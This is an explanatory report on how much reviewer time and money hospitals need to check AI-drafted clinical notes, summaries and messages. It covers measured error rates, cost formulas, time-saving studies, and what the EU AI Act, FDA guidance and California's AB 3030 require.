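# Verification budgets for AI outputs in clinical settings: why exhaustive checking is unaffordable

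## What gets checked, who checks it, and what a verification budget is

A verification budget is the reviewer time, money and attention that a hospital or clinic has in a given period for checking the work of its AI systems. Clinicians now use these systems to write up visits, summarise charts and draft replies to patients, and the US state of Utah is trying out one that renews prescriptions. A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note remains responsible for its content, so in principle someone checks the draft against the facts before it takes effect. But the software writes faster than clinicians can check, so any realistic budget leaves some of the work unchecked.

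### From recording to signature

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Pelletier, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation*, describe one used at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio. The parent gave verbal consent, the child agreed, and the clinician recorded the visit on a personal smartphone. The phone sent the encrypted recording to a cloud server, where speech-recognition software produced a transcript and a language model turned it into a draft note. After the visit, the clinician opened the draft in the vendor's web portal, read and edited it, moved it into the hospital's record system and signed it. The clinician could also open the transcript but didn't have to. Records and billing specialists audited notes from time to time, as they already did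 before the scribe was introduced.

The clinician can compare the draft with the transcript before signing, and auditors can review the signed note afterwards. Whether either check catches a mistake depends on where the mistake arose. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, Kuhn (2026) points out that each stage of the technology works only on what the previous stage passed along. If the software attributes the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note can record it as a complaint, and a reader who compares the note with the faulty transcript will find that they agree. If the doctor noticed a swollen ankle but never mentioned it aloud, the recording will lack it too, and only someone who was in the room can add it.

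But the clinician who was in the room has to check the draft from memory. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that the draft usually arrives after the consultation, and the clinician may have had several similar visits by the time they review it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, rated the quality of drafts from their own visits a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

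*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe used in Stanford's emergency department that fills four sections of the note within minutes of the recording ending. A further section attests that the clinician told the patient about the recording and reviewed the draft. This attestation is evidence that a review took place, but it doesn't measure how closely anyone read the draft.

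### Outputs and their sources

An output is one piece of AI work that is used in patient care. A check is a comparison of an output with its source. If the output is wrong, the reviewer corrects or stops it. In an exhaustive check, the reviewer compares every claim in every output with the source and looks for omissions.

A checker compares one claim at a time, and a single sentence can contain several. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* sets out the procedure for trainees: split the text into separate claims, decide what to compare each one with and how much evidence it needs, look at that evidence, and record a decision. For example, the invented sentence "She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily without side effects" contains a drug, a dose, a frequency and a denial of side effects, and any of the four could be wrong while the others are right.

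| Output | What a check compares it with |
|---|---|
| Visit note | The recording or transcript, and the clinician's memory of the visit |
| Chart summary | The notes, results and medication lists that it condenses |
| Discharge summary | The record of the hospital stay, including the reasons for each treatment |
| Patient-message draft | The patient's message and chart |
| Image reading | The image itself, and later findings such as a biopsy |
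| Suggested diagnosis | The history, the examination and the test results |
| Prescription renewal | The existing prescription, pharmacy records and the patient's answers |

The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* distinguishes drafts, which a clinician reads, edits and approves, from alerts and image flags, which the clinician must check against the patient's actual condition when making a decision. It calls the mental effort this work requires "verification burden".

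A second opinion from the same model does not count as a check on a suggested diagnosis, so the reviewer needs something outside the output to compare it with. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns against using a system to confirm its own diagnosis and cites a test of ten language models on written cases. When the testers asked "Are you sure?" without supplying new clinical information, overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

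For renewals, part of that outside evidence comes from a database. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes a programme in Utah in which Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their medicines and medical history, and consults a national pharmacy database to confirm that a valid prescription exists. The database can show whether a doctor once prescribed the drug, but whether the patient should still be taking it depends largely on the patient's answers, which are harder to confirm.

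### What can be wrong with an output

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians compared AI summaries with the original notes. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are old, but the definitions are still useful.

A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the source. One summary listed follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the original note never mentioned. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts correct information in the source. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, the scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies. Both are unsupported claims. An omission is clinically relevant information in the source that the output leaves out, as when one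 of the emergency summaries did not mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

A reader can spot some unsupported claims from the draft alone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as "geen lol" and wrote that the patient reported no fun. The same clinic found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A cardiologist would probably notice either error. At Davis, a draft said the patient was taking an anxiety medicine that was actually the spouse's. That sentence looks normal, so a reader has to know what was said in the room to see the mistake.

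Omissions are even harder to catch. Another Davis draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and the note would have read the same if the patient had never had those symptoms. To find an omission, a reviewer has to identify what matters in the source and then look for each item in the output. The effort grows with the length of the source, which for a chart summary may be years of records. A clinician who notices an omission while reading a draft is using memory as a second source.

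To identify omissions, reviewers must also decide what was relevant enough to include, and they can reasonably differ. Williams and colleagues counted missing information that the reviewer thought belonged in the summary, while the Davis physicians counted whatever they would have put in the note themselves. In the emergency study, the two reviewers initially agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracy and 91.9% of those about omission. Omissions are too common for a checking plan to ignore. Kuhn cites a test of five scribes on simulated visits in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

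### Three layers of checking

In point-of-use review, the clinician who signs, sends or acts on the output checks it before it takes effect. This can stop an error from reaching the patient. The clinician has to find the time for the review unless the employer sets time aside in the schedule. Reviewers may still miss errors, because people tend to scrutinise a machine's output less than they should, which psychologists call automation bias.

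An automated checker is software, usually a second language model, that compares the output with its source and flags suspected errors. The hospital or the vendor pays for the computing, and false flags take up clinicians' attention. If the checker runs before the output is signed, it can prevent harm as long as someone acts on its flags. An early related tool comes from pathology, where some laboratories use AI to predict how a tissue image would look under a special stain, and a program called AQuA checks the result for invented patterns. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* reports that AQuA has a detection accuracy of 99.8% and takes one to two seconds per field of view. That figure is weak evidence of how well a checker would work on clinical notes, because AQuA looks for known kinds of image fault, while a checker for notes has to work out whether a sentence agrees with a conversation.

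An audit checks a sample of outputs, usually after use, to estimate how often they are wrong. It comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a bad note, but the auditor can correct the record before the next reader relies on it. Audits are useful mainly because the hospital can act on the results by changing the tool's settings, warning users or withdrawing the tool. The hospital normally pays staff for the time they spend auditing, but pilots often rely on volunteers. The 31 Davis physicians rated 356 of the pilot's 7,545 notes without pay. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited random samples of their own notes. A clinician who missed an error when signing a note may well miss it again when auditing it, so self-audits probably undercount errors.

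Utah's plan shows how much the timing of review matters. The programme covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company, says these reviews happen before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and that clinicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients retrospectively. The comparison may be the same in both phases, but a doctor who finds an unsafe renewal in the first phase can stop it, while in the second the patient may already have taken the drug.

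Some checking falls to people who never agreed to do it. Preston and colleagues expect that schedulers, referral staff and later clinicians will have to interpret ambiguous notes without having heard the conversation. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts a case from an online forum for physicians. A rehabilitation clinician received an AI-written discharge summary that listed the patient's new medicines but gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant, and did not make clear whether the patient had had a seizure. The referring hospital had saved some writing time, but the receiving clinician had to work out the reasoning.

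### The verification budget

The phrase "verification budget" appears in the clinical literature in a narrower sense than the one given at the start. In *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* (November 2026), Atiku and Olakotan use it for the limit on the mental effort a clinician is willing to put into checking a tool. They argue that past that limit, clinicians stop weighing individual errors and reject the tool as a whole. One of their participants called the output "untrustworthy garbage".

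Their evidence comes from posts in seven healthcare communities on Reddit, collected between January 2024 and December 2025. They screened 2,645 segments of text. A first filter left 420, and a second, which required both a reference to time after rollout and a theme related to the tool's lasting value, left 39 incidents, all from five discussion threads.

Posts like these can show that some clinicians experience checking as tiring, unpaid work, and they can suggest how frustration leads people to abandon the software, but they can't show how common either is. People who post about software are more likely to be unhappy with it, as Atiku and Olakotan acknowledge, and their search used phrases such as "did not renew", which would bias the sample further towards unhappy users. Posters in the same thread also answer each other, so 39 incidents from five threads amount to fewer than 39 independent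 reports. As Atiku and Olakotan say, the study doesn't measure the point at which checking fails or establish that tired reviewers let unsafe notes through, so it is best read as a well-described hypothesis.

A hospital needs the wider sense of "verification budget" because it has to plan for time and money as well as attention. The limits on time and attention can also differ. For example, a manager may set aside an hour a day for checking, but a clinician may lose concentration well before the hour ends.

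Those minutes would most obviously come from the time the software saves. At Akron, clinicians spent 2.8 fewer minutes per appointment in the notes section of the record system. That figure came from the record system's logs, which probably missed time spent in the vendor's portal, where clinicians did their reviewing. Employers may also use the saved time for something else. One of the Reddit posters described a job offer that came with AI tools and an expectation of at least 21 patients a day. Atiku and Olakotan recommend that health systems count checking as work when they set workload targets.

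Clinicians already ration their checking, whether or not anyone has planned it. In the survey behind *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, they reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Some may have skipped only the passages they had good reason to trust, and others may have grown complacent, but the survey results don't show which.

A small example with assumed numbers shows the problem of deciding how to use limited review time. Suppose a physician receives 20 AI-drafted notes a day, an exhaustive check takes five minutes per note, and the schedule leaves 30 minutes for checking. Checking every note exhaustively would take 100 minutes. The physician could instead spend 90 seconds on each note, which is enough to catch a line about chemotherapy in a cardiology draft but probably too little to notice that weight loss was left out. Or the physician could check six notes exhaustively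 and sign the other 14 unread, in which case the choice of those six matters a great deal. Software might read all 20 first and point out the doubtful ones, though it would also flag some notes that have no errors.

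## Counting the outputs and pricing a full check

The cost of checking every output depends on the number of outputs, the minutes a reviewer needs for each one and the reviewer's wage. Hospitals know what they pay their staff, but counts of AI outputs mostly come from vendors, and few researchers have timed the checking separately from other paperwork.

### How many outputs there are

Epic, a market leader in electronic health records, sells a set of AI tools for clinicians called Art. One of them, Insights, writes a short summary of a patient's chart for the clinician to read before a visit. Epic said in early 2026 that clinicians used Insights more than 16 million times a month. That was nearly three times the November 2025 level, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, so the monthly figure may well be higher by now.

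The 16 million figure is the vendor's own count of uses. A doctor and a nurse may both open the same summary, or one doctor may open it twice, so the number of separate summaries is probably smaller. A company spokesperson also told Fierce Healthcare that 85% of customers were live with its generative AI. Each customer is a whole health organisation, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many clinicians use the tools or how often.

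Visit notes are harder to count nationally. In a study summarised by NEJM Clinician, 20% of about 8,600 outpatient clinicians had adopted an AI scribe. The researchers followed five US hospitals for more than two years (RheumNow, 2026), while scribes were still spreading, so 20% isn't a national rate for 2026. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* that nearly all major US health systems already use scribes. Both statements can be true, because a health system counts as a user once some of its clinicians use scribes.

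Counts from individual health systems are firmer. Sanmark and colleagues analysed 18 months of notes from Capio, a large healthcare provider in Sweden. Clinicians edited 236,153 AI-drafted notes, and another 138,196 drafts had no recorded edit, for a total of at least 374,000 drafts. At Akron Children's Hospital, Pelletier and colleagues counted 31,931 AI-drafted notes from 84 clinicians in about eight months. Those clinicians used the AI scribe for 69.5% of their appointments, so a hospital that budgets from appointment numbers alone would overestimate the work.

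For messages, even the local figures are indirect. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, says clinicians across its health system receive more than 5 million patient messages a year. The health system uses Epic's software to suggest replies, but 5 million is the number of incoming messages, so it is only an upper limit on the number of AI drafts that clinicians send.

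Drafts can also far outnumber the outputs that reach care. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which software redrafted summaries of patients' hospital stays every night, producing 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used the AI text in 57% of the discharges, or about 219. Budgeting for an exhaustive check of every draft would therefore mean nearly six times as many checks as budgeting only for the text that went into a discharge summary.

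### The cost formula

The cost of checking everything is:

cost = number of outputs × (minutes per check ÷ 60) × hourly wage

If each of the 16 million monthly uses of chart summaries counts as one output, and each check takes an assumed three minutes, checking them all takes 800,000 hours a month. That would require 5,000 full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month. At an assumed physician's wage of $120 an hour, it costs $96 million a month.

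Three minutes is probably too short for an exhaustive check of a chart summary. Jeffrey Ferranti, Duke Health's chief digital officer, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload* that a patient's record can run to thousands of pages. If each check took ten minutes, the total would rise to about 2.7 million hours a month and would require nearly 16,700 reviewers.

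Hospitals are unlikely to hire people only to check chart summaries, so the clinicians who open the summaries would have to check them. Checking 20 summaries a day at three minutes each would take a clinician an extra hour.

The same formula works for one clinician's visit notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes, cites two 2025 simulation studies, by Biro and colleagues and by Foo and colleagues, and reports that clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 20 notes a day takes 90 minutes. An exhaustive check would probably take longer, since a clinician who edits a draft corrects what looks wrong and doesn't necessarily compare every sentence with the recording.

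In practice, clinicians seem to spend less time than that. In the Swedish data, the median editing time was 93 seconds, but the mean was 226 seconds because some notes took far longer. A budget has to use the mean, because the total time includes those long edits. For 20 notes, the mean gives a total of 75 minutes, compared with 31 minutes using the median.

Those figures leave out the notes with no recorded edit. If each of those counts as zero seconds, the mean falls to about 143 seconds, or 48 minutes for 20 notes. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary-care study, found a similar result. Clinicians spent an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length revising the AI note. For a 15-minute consultation, that is a little over two minutes, or about 46 minutes for 20 patients.

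The Swedish measurement has errors in both directions. It ran from a clinician's first edit to the last, so it included any interruptions but excluded any reading before the first edit. A clinician who read a note carefully and found nothing to change would appear to have spent no time on it. Sanmark and colleagues also found that editing time didn't fall significantly as clinicians gained experience with the scribe, so a hospital shouldn't assume that practice will make checking faster. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, although the one who ran the statistics does not.

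Exhaustive checking looks even less feasible when the reviewer counts claims. Duke's Scout tool reads a patient's whole record and writes a summary. Five sampled outputs held 187 claims, about 37 each, while users averaged 6.03 minutes for the whole task. Even if they had spent all that time checking, they would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Five outputs are a small sample, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact count. At an assumed 30 seconds per claim, checking 37 claims would take over 18 minutes, about three times as long as the whole task took.

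Ferranti says that clinicians in a randomised trial, not yet peer reviewed, finished their tasks roughly 40% faster with Scout. If the 6.03 minutes comes from those tasks, they would have taken about ten minutes by hand, so Scout saved about four. Divided among 37 claims, that is six or seven seconds each. A user who spent more than that per claim on additional checking would have finished sooner by reading the chart without Scout.

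Software can read much more cheaply than people can. A query to ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about a patient's record, costs about $0.16, while five minutes of a physician's time costs $10 at $120 an hour. But a query alone doesn't check an output, and the physician still has to deal with whatever the software finds.

### What happens to the time saved

A simulation of primary-care visits shows how checking can take up some of the time an AI scribe saves. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, physicians spent a mean of 329 seconds charting without a scribe and 100 seconds with one. After the conversation with the patient ended, they took 209 seconds to finish with the scribe and 155 without it. They spent 40 seconds scrolling with the scribe and 10 without it. The whole encounter was about a minute shorter with the scribe,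 but that difference and the longer finishing time could both be due to chance.

The Stanford pilot shows how far a clinician's impression of the saving can differ from the measured saving. Each night, a tool called MedAgentBrief, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a summary from the patient's admission history and latest note, compared it with the earlier notes in date order and added citations. The eleven hospital physicians in the pilot received the drafts by secure email and could use or ignore them.

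More than 65% of the clinicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. The time physicians took to close the record also hardly changed. The pilot included only 11 physicians, so it can't rule out a modest saving, but it doesn't support the 15-minute estimates.

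The physicians may have noticed a real benefit and mistaken it for speed. Their average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers attribute to having a draft to refine instead of a blank page. But of the ten who answered the survey, two had higher burnout scores at the end and three reported more mental effort.

The physicians also rated 100 of the summaries for safety. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and judged that 88% of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. The researchers say that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but the 25% comes from physicians' own ratings, so it excludes any omission they overlooked.

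TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* reports that Epic presented data at a 2026 industry conference showing that Art helped clinicians complete discharge summaries 20–30% faster. This is a vendor's claim about a different tool, so the Stanford result doesn't refute it. A hospital that relies on the claim should ask whether the times came from logs or from clinicians' estimates, and whether they included the review.

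*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) did include the review and found a much larger saving. It studied therapists at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto. A commercial AI service extracted nine kinds of information from the patient's record, including past illnesses, physical function and the course of treatment. A spreadsheet macro then copied the text into the hospital's template. The therapist checked and corrected the text and chose which of the suggested diagnoses and past illnesses to include.

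Therapists timed themselves with a stopwatch on 16 summaries before the change and 22 after it. The median time fell from 23 minutes to 10. A statistical model that allowed for differences between therapists gave an estimated saving of 12.3 minutes (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 15.7). The study had no control group, and Nakano and Imura acknowledge that self-timing may have distorted the results.

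The ten minutes covers everything the therapist did, which makes it hard to price a check. The researchers didn't time the checking separately or measure how thorough it was. When the two researchers compared 11 AI drafts with the records statement by statement, they found at least one error in nine of the drafts. There were 19 hallucinations, 10 of them serious enough to affect the patient's care, and one omission. Many of the errors were old assessment results presented as current, which a therapist could catch only by looking them up or from memory. The therapists may have corrected all of these errors within their ten minutes, or they may have finished quickly because they missed some. The researchers didn't examine the finished summaries, so they can't tell which happened.

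*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant saving in time or effort. Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with long-term conditions were keeping to treatment and what to do next. Writing such a report by hand usually took at least 15 minutes. The physicians rated each draft on scales from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as their usual practice. The average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, which was not statistically distinguishable from 5. One physician rated reviewing the drafts as more work than writing the reports.

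The finding that review took about as long as writing therefore rests on ratings from three physicians, who were not timed. The Stanford pilot gives reason to be wary of such ratings because its physicians overestimated how much time they saved, but the physicians in this study reported saving none. The cases were also harder than average, since 14 of the 24 were urgent.

Even so, the physicians changed only about 8% of the text, and no draft had a safety-critical error. Corrections can't have taken much of their time, so they must have spent most of it reading and confirming what was already right. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' accountability for the whole report. That is plausible, but the pilot had no comparison in which physicians had less responsibility.

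The same result undermines a common way of estimating time savings. WashU IT cites a vendor's figure that clinicians kept 85% of the text in their AI-drafted notes, and estimates from this that they spent 85% less time drafting. But clinicians have to read the text they keep. Those in the 24-case pilot kept more than 90% of it and reported no time savings.

### What changes the price of a check

A reviewer can check a claim faster when the output links to its source. Every claim in a Scout summary links to the part of the record it came from, and Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, an assistant in testing in January 2026, also gives citations that users can open. A link saves the reviewer from searching through years of notes for one scan result, but the reviewer still has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. Links also can't show the reviewer what the output left out.

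The evidence that links save time is thin. The interface in the 24-case pilot put each section of text beside a chart of the relevant data, so that physicians could compare the two at a glance. They rated how easily they could find information at 5.08 on a scale where 5 means no change. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strong result, but it looks more like no improvement. Scout's faster times in the Duke trial don't show whether links save time either, because the comparison was with reading the chart by hand. To measure how much time the links save, researchers would need to time users of the same summaries with and without the links.

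Longer outputs contain more claims to verify, and longer sources take more time to search for omissions, so both make a full check more expensive. O'Kane and colleagues found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on their notes after adopting a scribe, but the notes grew longer. Whoever reads the note next then does part of the checking. A clinic could reduce its checking costs by asking for shorter notes, as long as the software leaves out only what the clinic doesn't need.

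AI can also save more time on longer documents, which leaves more time for checking. The Kyoto summaries took 23 minutes to write by hand, so there was plenty of time to save. Nakano and Imura cite an earlier pilot in two Japanese rehabilitation hospitals, where 12 therapists used AI for shorter treatment notes. Those notes took between five and six minutes with or without AI, which the researchers attributed to time spent editing and the therapists' inexperience with voice input.

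The time a check takes also depends on whether the reviewer was at the visit. A clinician who was there can check much of the note from memory, though memory may be unreliable, and may need the recording only for doubtful points. Someone who wasn't there has to listen to the recording or read the transcript. A clinician checking a chart summary is in a similar position, because the summary condenses visits to many other clinicians.

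Some hospitals pay an outside reviewer because the reviewer's time costs less. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a programme in Massachusetts in which AI drafted the note and a virtual scribe, a person working remotely, reviewed it, finalised it and entered it in the record. Suppose such a scribe earns $25 an hour and listens to an entire 15-minute visit. The review costs $6.25, while a physician's 4.5 minutes costs $9 at $120 an hour. But the physician still has to sign the note, and if they spend more than about 80 seconds reading it first, the two reviews cost more than the physician's alone. The hospital may still prefer this arrangement, because the scribe has listened to everything and the physician has more time for patients. All the wages and times here are assumptions except the 4.5 minutes.

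### When partial checks still leave a gain

An exhaustive check of an AI draft may take all the time the draft saved, but clinicians rarely do one, and less thorough checks often still leave them with a net saving. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a systematic review, pooled 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing. Documentation still took less time overall with AI (effect size −0.72, 95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.45).

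The direction of that result is more convincing than its size. Results varied widely across the studies, which measured time in different ways, and their pattern suggested that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished. O'Kane and colleagues also note that studies with financial ties to the product reported savings more consistently than studies without them.

Larger and better-controlled studies tend to find smaller savings. Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual practice (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Physicians who used a scribe called Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, according to the trade magazine 24x7, against 18 seconds in the comparison group, so only 23 seconds of the reduction can be attributed to the scribe. In the study of five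 US hospitals, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation but only 13 fewer in the record system overall, so some of the time probably moved to other tasks in the system.

These savings already allow for at least some of the checking clinicians do now. The useful question for a budget is how much more checking they could do before the saving disappears. Let *s* be the minutes saved per note, *c* the extra minutes for a fuller check and *f* the share of notes that get one. The clinician still comes out ahead if:

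*f* × *c* < *s*

Giving every note the fuller check means *f* = 1, so the extra check must take less time than the scribe saves. Akron's saving of 2.8 minutes per appointment would not cover an extra 4.5 minutes on every note, but would on about 62% of them. The table applies the same test to a clinician with an assumed 20 notes a day. It counts all 4.5 minutes as extra, although some of that work would overlap with what clinicians already do.

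| Source of the saving | Minutes saved over 20 notes | Notes that could get an extra 4.5-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Akron, from record-system logs | 56 | 12 |
| Capio, from clinicians' own estimates | 39 | 8 |
| Five US hospitals, documentation time per day | 16 | 3 |
| UCLA trial, Nabla against usual practice | 8 | 1 |

The Akron figure may be too generous, since the logs probably missed time in the vendor's portal. The Capio figure comes from a survey of 177 established users, which left out people who had given up on the scribe. Respondents estimated that a typical note took 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 without it. A hospital planning a budget would do better to start from the bottom half of the table, where a clinician would have time for a fuller check on one to three notes a day.

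When the reviewer and the clinician earn different wages, each side of the condition must be multiplied by the relevant wage to compare money instead of minutes. The condition shows only the point at which review starts to cost more than the software saves. A hospital may still choose to spend more than that, since the purpose of checking is to protect patients.

AI drafts replace notes that clinicians would write themselves. Hospitals have never checked every claim in those notes, which also have gaps. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. They also cite a direct comparison in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. Checking every claim in an AI draft therefore holds it to a stricter standard than clinicians'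 own notes have had to meet, though a clinic that checks less still needs some protection against invented details.

Short outputs leave the least time for extra checks. According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, initial pilots at Mayo Clinic saved nurses around 30 seconds per message when AI drafted the reply. If a nurse spends an extra minute comparing a draft with the patient's chart, that check uses up the time saved on two messages.

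## Finding out which checks the rules require

Before a hospital allocates its checking time, it has to find out how much of that time must go to checks required by law or professional guidance. For each rule, it needs to know which outputs a person must check, how thoroughly, and whether checking a sample would be enough. Laws on AI and medical devices mostly regulate the software and rarely require anyone to check a particular output. Guidance for clinicians is stricter and generally calls for someone to review every AI-written note before it enters the record.

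### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 requires human oversight only of systems the Act classes as high-risk. A documentation tool isn't high-risk merely because it writes clinical text, as *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* explains.

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. Those laws include the one on medical devices, under which an organisation called a notified body does the assessment.

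This rule therefore doesn't cover a scribe that isn't a medical device. It also doesn't cover a low-risk device that its maker can certify without a notified body, but few AI products qualify. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need a notified body and so count as high-risk. A hospital can ask the vendor whether its product is a medical device in the EU and, if so, whether a notified body had to assess it.

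An AI feature inside a medical device can also count as a safety component, even if the vendor sells it as a way to save time. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. It counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose isn't safety. Software that only schedules the heating doesn't count, because the worst result is a cold house or a bigger bill. An incorrect output can count as a malfunction if the danger is more than theoretical. The guidelines were open for comment until 23 July and add no new obligations, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

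Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients. A system on that list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

The law doesn't set a number of checks, even for high-risk systems. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

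The article requires a human check of individual outputs in only one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a facial image. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article has no similar rule for health care, so a hospital could argue that sampling is proportionate for a low-risk output. That argument would be much harder to make for an output that could injure a patient before an auditor saw it.

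The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the companies that provide AI systems. It concludes that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A clinic's schedule is part of that context, and the vendor doesn't control it. Clinicians who have been warned not to trust a draft too readily may still lack the time to read it.

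These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the law firm CMS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that signs a long contract for an AI scribe now may still be using it when the duties take effect.

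### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals does not count as a device. The guidance, last revised on 29 January, isn't binding, but the criteria it interprets come from a statute.

To stay outside device regulation, software must work from ordinary medical information and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

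The requirement for independent review comes closest to a rule about checking. FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language what information the software uses and how developers built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show relevant patient facts and flag any missing data.

Two of FDA's examples show how detailed this information has to be. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by the results of past studies, gives the clinician the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. FDA does not regard it as a device. Another program ranks treatments for depression in a similar way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the matching studies. FDA regards it as a device, even though it shows the clinician which patient information it used.

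The test is whether a clinician can review the evidence behind a recommendation, but the clinician doesn't have to review it. FDA wrote the guidance for industry and its own staff, so a doctor who accepts a recommendation without opening the evidence hasn't breached it. For the same reason, the guidance neither requires a check of every output nor sets a sampling rate.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails FDA's test because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the recommendation. FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

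FDA's examples reduce the uncertainty a little. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it does intend to enforce them when the pain is acute and follows an injury. Similarly, it doesn't intend to enforce them against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does if the software predicts the risk in the next 24 hours.

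FDA's test covers time pressure from urgent medical decisions but not from a clinician's full schedule. A clinician who uses a chart summary before a routine visit may have only a few seconds to check each claim.

Many documentation tools can pass the test or avoid it. FDA says patient summaries, such as discharge papers, can stay outside device regulation. It also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report for a professional to review and finalise. Software that analyses the image itself is a device. A scribe that only writes up a conversation makes no recommendation, so the test matters little until the vendor adds suggested diagnoses or treatments.

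### California's rule on patient messages

California's AB 3030, as enacted in 2024, applies when a health facility or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. A message is exempt if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

Clinics can therefore either check a message or label it. If staff read only a sample, the clinic may send the unread messages only with the notice. The exemption doesn't define how thorough the review must be. A nurse might read a draft, find it sensible and send it without opening the chart, and so miss a wrong dose.

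Adding the notice takes almost no time, whereas even a brief comparison with the chart could take more time than the AI draft saved. A clinic that chooses the notice for that reason complies with AB 3030, but its patients may still receive incorrect advice.

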